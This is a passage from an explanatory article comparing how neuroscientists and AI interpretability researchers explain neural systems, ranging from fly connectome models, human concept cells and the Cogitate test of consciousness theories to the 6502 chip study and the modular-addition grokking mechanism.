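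The training determined the unknown properties of the cells and synapses, much as gradient descent determines the weights of a language model. But many possible networks fit the wiring, and the researchers had to know what the circuit was for in order to search among them. In Marr's terms, they supplied the computational level themselves. That was reasonable for motion vision, which biologists have studied for decades. It would be much harder for a circuit whose purpose nobody knows, and Shiu and colleagues point out that models trained this way need a clearly defined task and usually have far more adjustable parameters than their own model.

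Wiring alone can suggest what a neuron does. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Sebastian Seung (2024) studied six cell types in the fly's visual system. From their connections, he predicted that they signal the orientation of edges, which would help the fly see shapes. He presented this as a prediction for physiologists to test.

Without such tests, the same map can support different conclusions. Studies that trace paths through the fly's connectome find a short route between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread across the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead models how activity would change over time, and finds small groups of neurons that have little effect on the rest. Researchers would have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out how far signals travel.

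### More flies, and a cubic millimetre of mouse

The 2024 map stops at the neck, but the map in Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report 125 million synaptic connections and call the map the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

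With maps of both sexes, researchers can look for wiring differences that might explain why males and females differ in courtship and aggression. They can also see where wiring varies between individual flies.

Another team published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord in 2026. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that control of walking and flying appears to be spread across local modules, contrary to older theories of central command. In AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026), one of the researchers said the map had shown that "most of our hypotheses are too simple".

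For mammals, the most detailed combined record of wiring and activity comes from about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of this project, called MICrONS. The researchers first recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that they reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses. These neurons are fewer than one in a thousand of those in a mouse's brain, and many of their inputs come from cells outside the imaged tissue.

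The foundation model is an artificial network trained on recorded activity. It can predict how neurons will respond to kinds of images that were not in its training, and it has also been used to predict features of the neurons' anatomy. Shiu and colleagues did the reverse, predicting activity from structure. Predicting structure from activity can show that the two are related without explaining how the structure produces the activity.

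### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but it released no scientific paper with the announcement. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. A co-founder called it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce multiple behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years.

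Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. The company's engineers combined Shiu's brain model with the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues and an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, and uses the firing of a few output neurons to make the body turn, walk, groom or feed. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move.

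The engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They describe the visual input as "somewhat 'decorative'", because it has little influence on what the fly does. They also say the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

This makes it hard to tell what the connectome contributed. The brain-emulation group Carboncopies argues that the body model already has the ability to walk and can convert even a noisy signal into steps. A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington made a similar point with a deliberately absurd simulated animal, the digital sphinx. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random. After they trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor activity into leg movements,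 the sphinx walked very much like a fly.

Brunton's team argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, but one referee complained that they hadn't tested this. Another thought the result might not be entirely meaningless, because worms and flies both move rhythmically and the trained network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The warning still applies to Eon's video. Shiu and colleagues had shown that shuffling the wiring stopped the response to sugar, but the video would need a comparable test for walking. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

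Many amateur projects followed the release of the male connectome in September 2026, including a fly that appears to play the video game Beat Saber. Its creator acknowledged that the fly had been trained on one track and couldn't play others. Mineault writes that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that running that loop with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

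### Hunger, learning and choice

Biologists can now explain some reflexes and sensory pathways in the fly well enough to predict what happens when they activate or silence a particular cell. These explanations mostly cover what a circuit does at one moment and leave out the animal's condition. A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar more readily than a full one, though their wiring may be the same. Experiments have traced much of this effect to changes in the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to. The simulation doesn't model hunger, so whoever runs it has to choose how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons fire.

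Learning raises a similar problem, because a connectome records the wiring at one time and the simulated connections never change. Researchers have made progress where they could combine a connectome with other evidence. Januszewski and Jain describe work on a hindbrain circuit that learns to predict sensory signals in the elephantnose fish. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date, though it covers only one specialised circuit.

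Choices are even harder to explain. Another team activated the walking and sugar neurons together in Shiu's model to find neurons that stop a fly walking when it tastes sugar. The result explains how one signal can interrupt another, but not how a fly weighs food against a possible mate, or why it responds differently to the same scene an hour later. Mapping a whole human brain is far beyond current methods, so researchers studying human thought have to work from recordings of a tiny fraction of the cells.

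## Recording single neurons in people: what is known about human thought

Nearly everything we know about single human neurons comes from patients, because researchers can't breed people whose neurons respond to light, and doctors won't implant electrodes in a healthy brain just for science.

Some people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite medication, and a surgeon may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start. To locate it, the medical team places thin electrodes deep in the brain and waits for seizures, often for a week or more. Fine wires at the electrode tips can also pick up the pulses of individual cells. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedures. The patients are awake, and many agree to look at pictures while they wait. Doctors choose the electrode sites for medical reasons, and many are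 in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep behind each temple that includes the hippocampus and is needed to form new memories.

### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known study of this kind, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), recorded 993 units in eight patients. A unit is one cell, or a few cells whose signals the electrode couldn't separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to quite different pictures of the same person, animal, object or landmark. According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, one neuron fired to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Another fired to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, even in her Catwoman mask.

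In later experiments, some of these cells also responded to a person's written name and to a synthetic voice speaking it. A photograph, a string of letters and a sound have almost nothing in common physically, so the cells, which researchers call concept cells, seem to respond to who the person is.

In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin independently suggested that small groups of cells, or even single cells, might stand for familiar things. Lettvin's version became known as the "grandmother cell". If a brain had only one cell for each person, researchers would almost never find it. Suppose one neuron in a million responds to any given person. A session with 50 neurons and 90 pictures tests 4,500 pairs, so researchers should find a match about once in 220 sessions. Quian Quiroga's team found dozens in 21 sessions. Each person must therefore activate far more than one cell in a million,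 and each cell probably responds to several things. If a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and each activates one cell in a thousand, the average cell responds to ten of them.

The recordings contain hints of this. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, but not to a picture of Aniston beside her former husband, Brad Pitt. *An extension of the localist representation theory* still argues that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells. It cites a neuron that, in one session, fired only to Saddam Hussein's picture, written name and spoken name. But a session can test only a tiny part of what a patient knows.

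### Thinking about a person

Someone who sees a photograph of Aniston may recall a scene from *Friends*, wonder how old she is or decide to watch a film. The same cell could fire in each case, so a researcher can learn from its firing whom the thought is about but not what the thought is. "Kudrow teased Aniston" and "Aniston teased Kudrow" involve the same two people, so the brain needs more than two active groups of cells to tell them apart. A concept cell's response also doesn't explain how the brain recognized Halle Berry behind a mask. Other cells process the face, and concept cells don't fire until about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears.

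People may not need concept cells to think about someone they know. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and recognise people he had known for years, but he formed almost no new lasting memories. This fits Quian Quiroga's view that these cells help form and link memories.

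More recent experiments have tested how context affects the responses of such cells. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (2025), Quian Quiroga's group had patients learn two stories about the same person or place. Nearly all the cells that responded to the person or place responded equally in both stories. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026), Bausch, Niediek and colleagues had patients answer different questions about pairs of pictures, such as which of the two things shown is bigger. The cells that responded to the pictures were mostly separate from those that responded to the question. The brain has to combine the two to answer, and a list of what each cell responds to doesn't explain how.

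### Neurons that respond to word meaning

Language gives more direct access to thought than photographs of actors do. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded from 287 neurons in 13 people. The patients were awake for surgery to place a deep brain stimulator, rather than electrodes for epilepsy, and the team recorded briefly from the left prefrontal cortex before the stimulator was placed. Each patient listened to about 130 sentences.

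The researchers represented each word's meaning as a vector of 300 numbers, which a program had derived from how words occur together in a large body of text. The vector for "rain" is more similar to the one for "clouds" than to the one for "dad". The researchers sorted the words into nine groups, including food, animals, actions and family, and tested whether each neuron fired differently for one group than for the rest. Of the neurons tested, 48 did, or about one in six, and most of these responded to only one group.

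The neurons distinguished "sun" from "son" more sharply than "son" from "dad", so they weren't simply responding to sound. They were also much less selective when patients heard the same words in a jumbled list instead of in sentences, although their overall firing rate was similar.

A classifier using all the selective neurons together picked the right group for a new word 36% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. That is good evidence that the cells carry information about meaning, but the classifier was still usually wrong, even though it only had to choose among nine broad groups. In the main set of recordings, it scored 26% on the tenth of words that were easiest to predict from the preceding sentence and 10% on the hardest tenth, which is no better than guessing. Jamali and colleagues also note that nobody knows how cells like these combine word meanings into the meaning of a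 phrase. And because the team only recorded the cells' activity, we don't know whether the patients needed these cells to understand the words.

### A code spread over many cells

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex respond to a combination of factors, so no simple label describes them. Whether such a cell fires may depend on a picture, the picture's place in a sequence and the current task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Interpretability researchers found something similar in an artificial neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

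For a long time researchers tended to pass over such cells. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, argued that they are useful because they are mixed. Imagine a monkey that should press a lever for a face under a green light or a house under a red light, but not for a face under red or a house under green. One cell, F, fires for faces and another, R, fires for red light. A downstream cell that adds up F and R can't solve the task. If a face alone is enough to trigger a press, and red light alone is enough, then a face under red light is more than enough, and the monkey presses when it shouldn't. Now add a mixed cell, M, that fires only for a face under red light. The total

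F + R − 2M

is 1 in the two cases where the monkey should press and 0 in the other two.

The mixture has to be nonlinear for this to work, because a cell that only added F and R would give the downstream cell nothing new. When a population contains many different nonlinear mixtures, neuroscientists call its activity high-dimensional, and simple downstream cells can learn many different rules from it. Rigotti's team analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. The activity was high-dimensional when the monkeys answered correctly, but the dimensionality collapsed when they made mistakes. This links the mixing to behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the collapse caused the mistakes.

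Researchers disagree about how much of this mixing the brain does. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compares a prefrontal area with a parietal one and finds only limited nonlinear selectivity in both. It is also unclear how the mixtures arise. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections could explain only part of the pattern in the monkeys' cells. Coding also differs between brain areas. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, contrast the graded responses of cells in the visual cortex with the selective responses of cells in the medial temporal lobe.

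Researchers can decode the activity of a whole population of neurons at once, but decoding doesn't show which other cells that activity affects, or how.

### Two theories of consciousness

A person who remembers Aniston's name can say it, write it down or use it in a plan. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed, is the best-known attempt to explain what makes the name available for all these purposes. As *Are we ever aware of concepts?* summarises the theory, specialised processes handle a lot of information in parallel and unconsciously. A little of it, usually what matters for the person's current goals, crosses a threshold and enters a "workspace" that shares it with the systems for speech, memory and planning. According to the theory, being conscious of something is simply having it shared in this way.

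The workspace depends on neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal cortex. Its proponents expect the switch to be sudden. *Distilling the neural correlates of conscious perception* (Dehaene, 2026) describes it as a phase transition, in which a subset of workspace neurons "ignites" and broadcasts signals back to the rest of the brain. Researchers have since looked for a workspace inside the AI model Claude.

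In integrated information theory, the main rival, Giulio Tononi starts from experience, which is unified and rich in detail, and asks what kind of physical system could have it. He answers that the system's parts must affect one another so thoroughly that it can't be divided without losing something. A quantity called phi measures this. If two halves of a system don't affect each other, the phi of the whole is zero, however complicated each half is. Tononi and his colleagues think that the back of the cortex is the likely seat of consciousness because of its dense local connections, and that the prefrontal cortex isn't necessary.

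### The Cogitate test

Supporters of each theory had mostly run their own experiments. The Cogitate Consortium brought both camps together with neutral researchers. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the agreed predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, and the neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

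Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had blood flow in their brains tracked by fMRI, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields measured, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. All of them looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing forwards or to either side. They had to spot a few targets, such as one particular face. The researchers concentrated on the other pictures, which people saw clearly but didn't need to respond to.

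Both camps expected to find information about what people saw, but in different places. A classifier using the electrode recordings could distinguish faces from objects more than 95% of the time from the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time from the prefrontal cortex (chance was 50%). It could identify which way a face was turned only from the back of the cortex. This is awkward for the workspace theory, because people were surely conscious of which way the face was turned.

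The workspace theory's prediction about timing failed more clearly. Under the theory, the prefrontal cortex should ignite when a picture appears and again when it vanishes, since the contents of consciousness change both times. The team found strong responses to the appearance, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The team did find such pairs at ten sites in the visual cortex, so the method could detect them.

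Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture was shown. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, which was enough to meet the test set for the prediction, although information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. They had also predicted sustained synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects, because the theory identifies an experience with how the parts of a system affect one another. The team found only brief synchrony, and not at the predicted frequencies.

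Integrated information theorists saw the results as support for their claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness, and blamed the missing synchrony partly on sparse coverage. Coverage of the early visual areas was indeed sparse, with only 12 electrodes compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* that the study had confirmed ignition at onset. They added that it could not test their central claim about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because it used only clearly visible pictures.

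That is true, but they had accepted the prediction about offset before anyone saw the results. In the protocol for a follow-up in monkeys and mice (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the theory no longer makes a strong prediction about offset.

The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Ferrante's team acknowledges that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested predictions about where and when the brain should be active. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that several other theories share the predictions that failed. A failure therefore counts against a type of prediction without singling out one theory.

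Highfield (2026) describes a paper in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior figures in the field, argue that grand theories of consciousness haven't proved their worth. Even if the workspace theory had passed every test, it would explain how a thought becomes available to the rest of the brain, but not how the brain arrived at it.

### Language models as predictors of brain activity

Neuroscientists now also use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. To compare the two, they record brain activity while people read or listen to sentences, and run the same sentences through a language model. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts the brain's responses from the model's activations, and test it on sentences they left out of the fitting.

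Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models in this way. In one set of scans, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better. The team took this as evidence that the human language system, too, is shaped by prediction.

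Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Brain scans drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar responses whatever they mean. Earlier researchers had split the sentences at random, which put close neighbours of the test sentences into the fitting set. With this split, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the responses better than the language models did. Sentence length, position in the passage and simple word vectors accounted for most of what the models predicted when the team kept neighbours together.

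Some of the match is real, however. Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a model to choose new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses, and the sentences did so in new people. The link is weaker in single cells. When Jamali and colleagues compared distances between word vectors with differences in the neurons' firing, the correlation was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

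### Prediction and explanation

Even if the predictions became perfect, neuroscientists might not understand language in the brain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* defends the need for understanding, though it acknowledges that most of the public will be content without a theory if an accurate model leads to better drugs or to a pattern of stimulation that stops seizures. It cites an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted future positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to infer the force of gravity, the law it implied changed with the part of the data they examined. It had learned many local rules of thumb instead of one law, so there was no reason to trust it to guide a rocket.

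The Transmitter's *Trading places* suggests connecting the two goals by treating a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so headaches might help predict which patients will improve. But if a patient takes a painkiller, the headache goes away and the improvement remains, which shows that the headache isn't part of the mechanism. A program that only observes patients can't determine whether something that predicts improvement also helps cause it.

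By this standard, the experiment by Tuckute's team improves on passive prediction, because they chose the sentences and got the effect they wanted. But they changed only the input, not the brain, and many different mechanisms could respond to those sentences in the same way.

Intervening inside the brain is harder, partly for ethical reasons and partly because neurons can work in combination, so a researcher may have to silence them in groups. Thirty neurons form more than a billion possible groups, and each additional neuron doubles the number. In the worst case, a researcher would have to test every group. Real circuits may have enough structure to allow shortcuts, but nobody can assume this in advance.

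### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone hears "Who played Rachel in *Friends*?" and answers "Jennifer Aniston". Neuroscientists know which areas process the sounds, and they know that some prefrontal neurons respond differently to different kinds of word within half a second. With an electrode in the right place, they might record a cell that starts firing just before the person says the name. They also know which areas control speech, and a surgeon can briefly stop a patient from naming a picture by passing current through a language area.

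Researchers can't make the patient say "Lisa Kudrow" instead, and they don't know what procedure the brain used to pick one actress from the cast. Explanations of language models also fall short at this level of Marr's scheme. But researchers can record and change every unit in a model, which no one can do with every cell in a person's brain. They can use systems whose workings they already know to test whether a complete recording would be enough to find the procedure.

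## Two systems with known answers: a video-game chip and a network that adds

Neuroscientists can rarely check an explanation of a brain against the right answer, because nobody knows it. But engineers designed computer chips, and textbooks explain how they work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied an early chip as if it were an animal, using the standard methods of neuroscience.

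The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had removed its casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors, or electrical switches, connect. This gave a complete connectome and, unlike the worm's or the fly's, it comes with the exact rule that each part follows. A program could therefore simulate the voltage on every wire while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, the three "behaviours" in the study. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so Jonas and Kording recorded the chip as it started each game.

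They knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, such as "add the number in register A to the number in register B" (a register holds one number). It switches on the parts that carry out the instruction, stores the result and fetches the next one. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, one for each binary digit. Each smaller adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. An engineer can use any of these levels to explain the one above it.

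### Transistors that only one game needs

Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 were necessary for only one.

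No transistor in the 6502 is specific to Donkey Kong, but if the last group were neurons, they would get the most attention, and someone might call one of them a Donkey Kong cell. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from one column of a binary sum to the next. If Donkey Kong needs that carry while it starts up and the other two games don't, damage to the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. The experimenter could repeat the result many times without learning that the transistor helps to add, and couldn't predict what would happen in a fourth game.

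Unlike the songbird's brain, the chip doesn't readjust after damage, and the lesions were more precise than any surgeon's. They correctly showed which transistors each game depended on, but it would be a mistake to infer a transistor's role from that dependence.

Recording the transistors was no more helpful. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted how often a transistor spiked against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors strongly preferred a particular brightness, much as some neurons in the visual cortex prefer a particular kind of image. None of the five shown in the paper is directly related to the pixel's brightness, and their preferences probably came from differences between stages of the game. The evidence for concept cells is better, since they respond to names and voices as well as pictures, but their preferences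 don't show what they contribute either.

They also used a program to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into types by their connections. It found transistors that hold a value between ticks of the chip's clock, others that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and others that control when registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups are real, although physically the chip has only one type of transistor. But nobody could learn from them that the chip carries out a list of instructions.

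Jonas and Kording used Granger causality to see which regions of the chip influence each other. This method tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds running results. But for Donkey Kong it also found communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording could tell the correct connections from the wrong ones because they already knew how the chip works, but a neuroscientist with a similar diagram of the brain has no such knowledge to check it against.

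Other methods gave results that looked just as much like those from real brains. The average activity of a region had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that determines whether the chip reads from memory or writes to it. The method had correctly identified these signals, but this explained very little about how the chip works.

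### Is the comparison fair?

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from the chip to the brain, because neurons are more complicated than transistors, receive far more inputs and work in parallel on a much larger scale. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it has no random noise, and experimenters can record and change all of it.

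This result is a good reason to doubt that understanding will follow once neuroscientists have enough data, but it doesn't prove that the same methods must fail in brains. For example, if areas of the brain are more specialised than parts of a chip, the preferences of single cells might be more informative there. Jonas and Kording concede this, though they suspect that the specialisation is partly an illusion.

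A better objection is that starting a video game is a bad experiment because it uses many of the chip's functions at once. A competent neuroscientist would choose a task that isolates one of them. Jonas and Kording accept much of this too. If they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, the lesions could have been much more meaningful. But they reply that neuroscientists can't usually do this, because even simple laboratory tasks require an animal to pay attention, perceive something and move. An experimenter also has to suspect that the chip adds before choosing addition as the task.

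Fly researchers have been more successful, but Shiu's team could ask a narrow question because they knew where the feeding pathway starts and ends. Asking such a question about the 6502 would require already knowing something about its design.

Removing something larger than a single transistor, such as the whole graphics chip, might be more revealing. Jonas and Kording expect that this would roughly separate the functions, but they don't count it as understanding. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) had already imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by a hammer and finds that the ones with no picture all have damage to the video card. She is right that the card is necessary for a picture, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

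### Artificial networks as test subjects

Anyone who thinks a chip is too unlike a brain could try the same tools on an artificial neural network. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, presented a plan for such tests but did not report results. Many of the tools assume that the brain consists of simple units that work in parallel and affect one another through their connections, and artificial networks are built that way.

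Unlike Jonas and Kording, Lindsay thinks it's an advantage if nobody knows the correct explanation beforehand. A researcher who already knows how a system works may find what they expect and credit the tool for it. Lindsay would judge a tool by whether it leads to a successful experiment. A tool would get the lowest grade if it produces nothing interpretable, a higher one if it only gives some intuition, a higher one still if it suggests a specific experiment, and the highest if that experiment confirms what it suggested.

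Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis might separate its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. Researchers could then remove the noise patterns from the network and see whether it recognises the digits better, as it should if the analysis was right. Lindsay also wants researchers to announce which tools and networks they will test and publish every result, because failures might otherwise go unpublished.

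Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell with a strong preference for something is important for recognising it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which the preferences of single units mattered much less than that assumption implies, and sometimes stronger preferences went with worse performance. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a similar result from her own team, which found units that were active only when certain objects were present but had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify objects.

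Lesions have been more informative when the tasks were well chosen. The Transmitter also describes an experiment by Katharina Dobs and her colleagues, who trained one network to identify 450 types of object and name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. Disabling some of the later units made the network worse at faces or at objects, but not at both. They also trained a network to categorise food and, to their surprise, found separate units for it. Other teams have since found areas in the human brain that specialise in food. The lesions showed which units were specialised, but not how the network recognises a face.

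At a workshop in 2023, Lindsay proposed that neuroscience and AI research merge into a field called "neural systems understanding". She said that neuroscience, "in my opinion, is not delivering". Interpretability researchers also have to find out whether their tools work, including the sparse autoencoders they use to break activations into features.

### Adding on a circle

The best example of a successful explanation comes from a network that does one kind of addition. On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, you subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

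The network has a single attention layer, followed by a feed-forward layer of 512 units. Nothing built into it indicates that the token for 30 comes after the token for 29, or that the tokens represent quantities. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the team used 30% of them for training. The network soon memorised these but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly started to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

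Nanda's team worked out the procedure that the network had learned. It places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, but with neighbouring numbers some distance apart. For a frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns through an angle

w = 2πk/113

which is k/113 of a full turn. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, each step is about 44.6 degrees, so 100 lands at 140.2 degrees and 30 at 258.1 degrees, after complete turns are removed.

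The network represents each of these angles by its cosine and sine. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 100 and 30, the first line gives (−0.768)(−0.207) − (0.640)(−0.978) = 0.785. This is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, the angle of 17 on the circle. The network follows the "subtract 113" rule without doing a subtraction, because going all the way round a circle leads back to the same point.

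It still has to turn the angle into an answer. For every possible answer c, the output layer uses another identity to compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score measures how closely the position of c matches the total angle. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle to pick out the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 14, the number 25 lands only 3.2 degrees from 17 and scores 0.998. Adding the score from k = 35 puts 25 far behind, but 33 is still close. The network adds the scores from all five frequencies, and only the right answer scores well on every circle. The table shows the totals for 100 + 30 if all frequencies count equally, as they roughly do in the network.

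| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 14 and 35 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 2.000 | 5.000 |
| 18 | 0.712 | 0.345 | −1.967 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 1.395 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 1.955 | 2.590 |

No other wrong answer beats the 2.590 that 33 gets (1 ties with it), so 17 wins comfortably.

### How the team checked the explanation

The first clue was that the network's activity rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. The team found that 433 of the 512 feed-forward units each mostly followed a simple formula with a single frequency. The output layer read almost entirely from ten directions in the units' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

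The network might still not have used this pattern. To check, the team used their account to predict which changes would damage the network and which would be harmless, and then made those changes. Before the changes, the network's error on new sums was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | Up 3% |
| Keep only the parts of the units' activity that the identities call for | Down 77% |
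| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the scores | Down 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output layer reads | Down 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | Rises to 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also seriously hurt performance. An error of 5.27 is worse than guessing, since giving each of the 113 answers an equal chance produces an error of only 4.73. More surprisingly, the network improved when the team deleted what their account left out, which had apparently been interfering slightly.

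These experiments are lesions, like those of Jonas and Kording, who damaged every transistor in turn and got a list of what broke. Nanda's team, however, had a specific procedure in mind, so they could predict what each lesion should show, and the results could have proved them wrong.

The explanation also let the team track progress that didn't show in the network's answers. At points throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular method, while its results on new sums hardly changed. Its results on new sums jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. The team still could not have predicted when the jump would come.

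Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered the procedure, which is slightly too strong. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they showed what the feed-forward layer produces but not how its units produce it. The paper's subtitle says such layers compute numerical integration, which means they approximate an area by adding up many thin slices.

### A different procedure for the same sum

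In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59 and found that they learned the task in different ways. Some used the procedure above, which the team calls the Clock. Others also put the numbers on a circle, but averaged the two positions instead of adding the angles.

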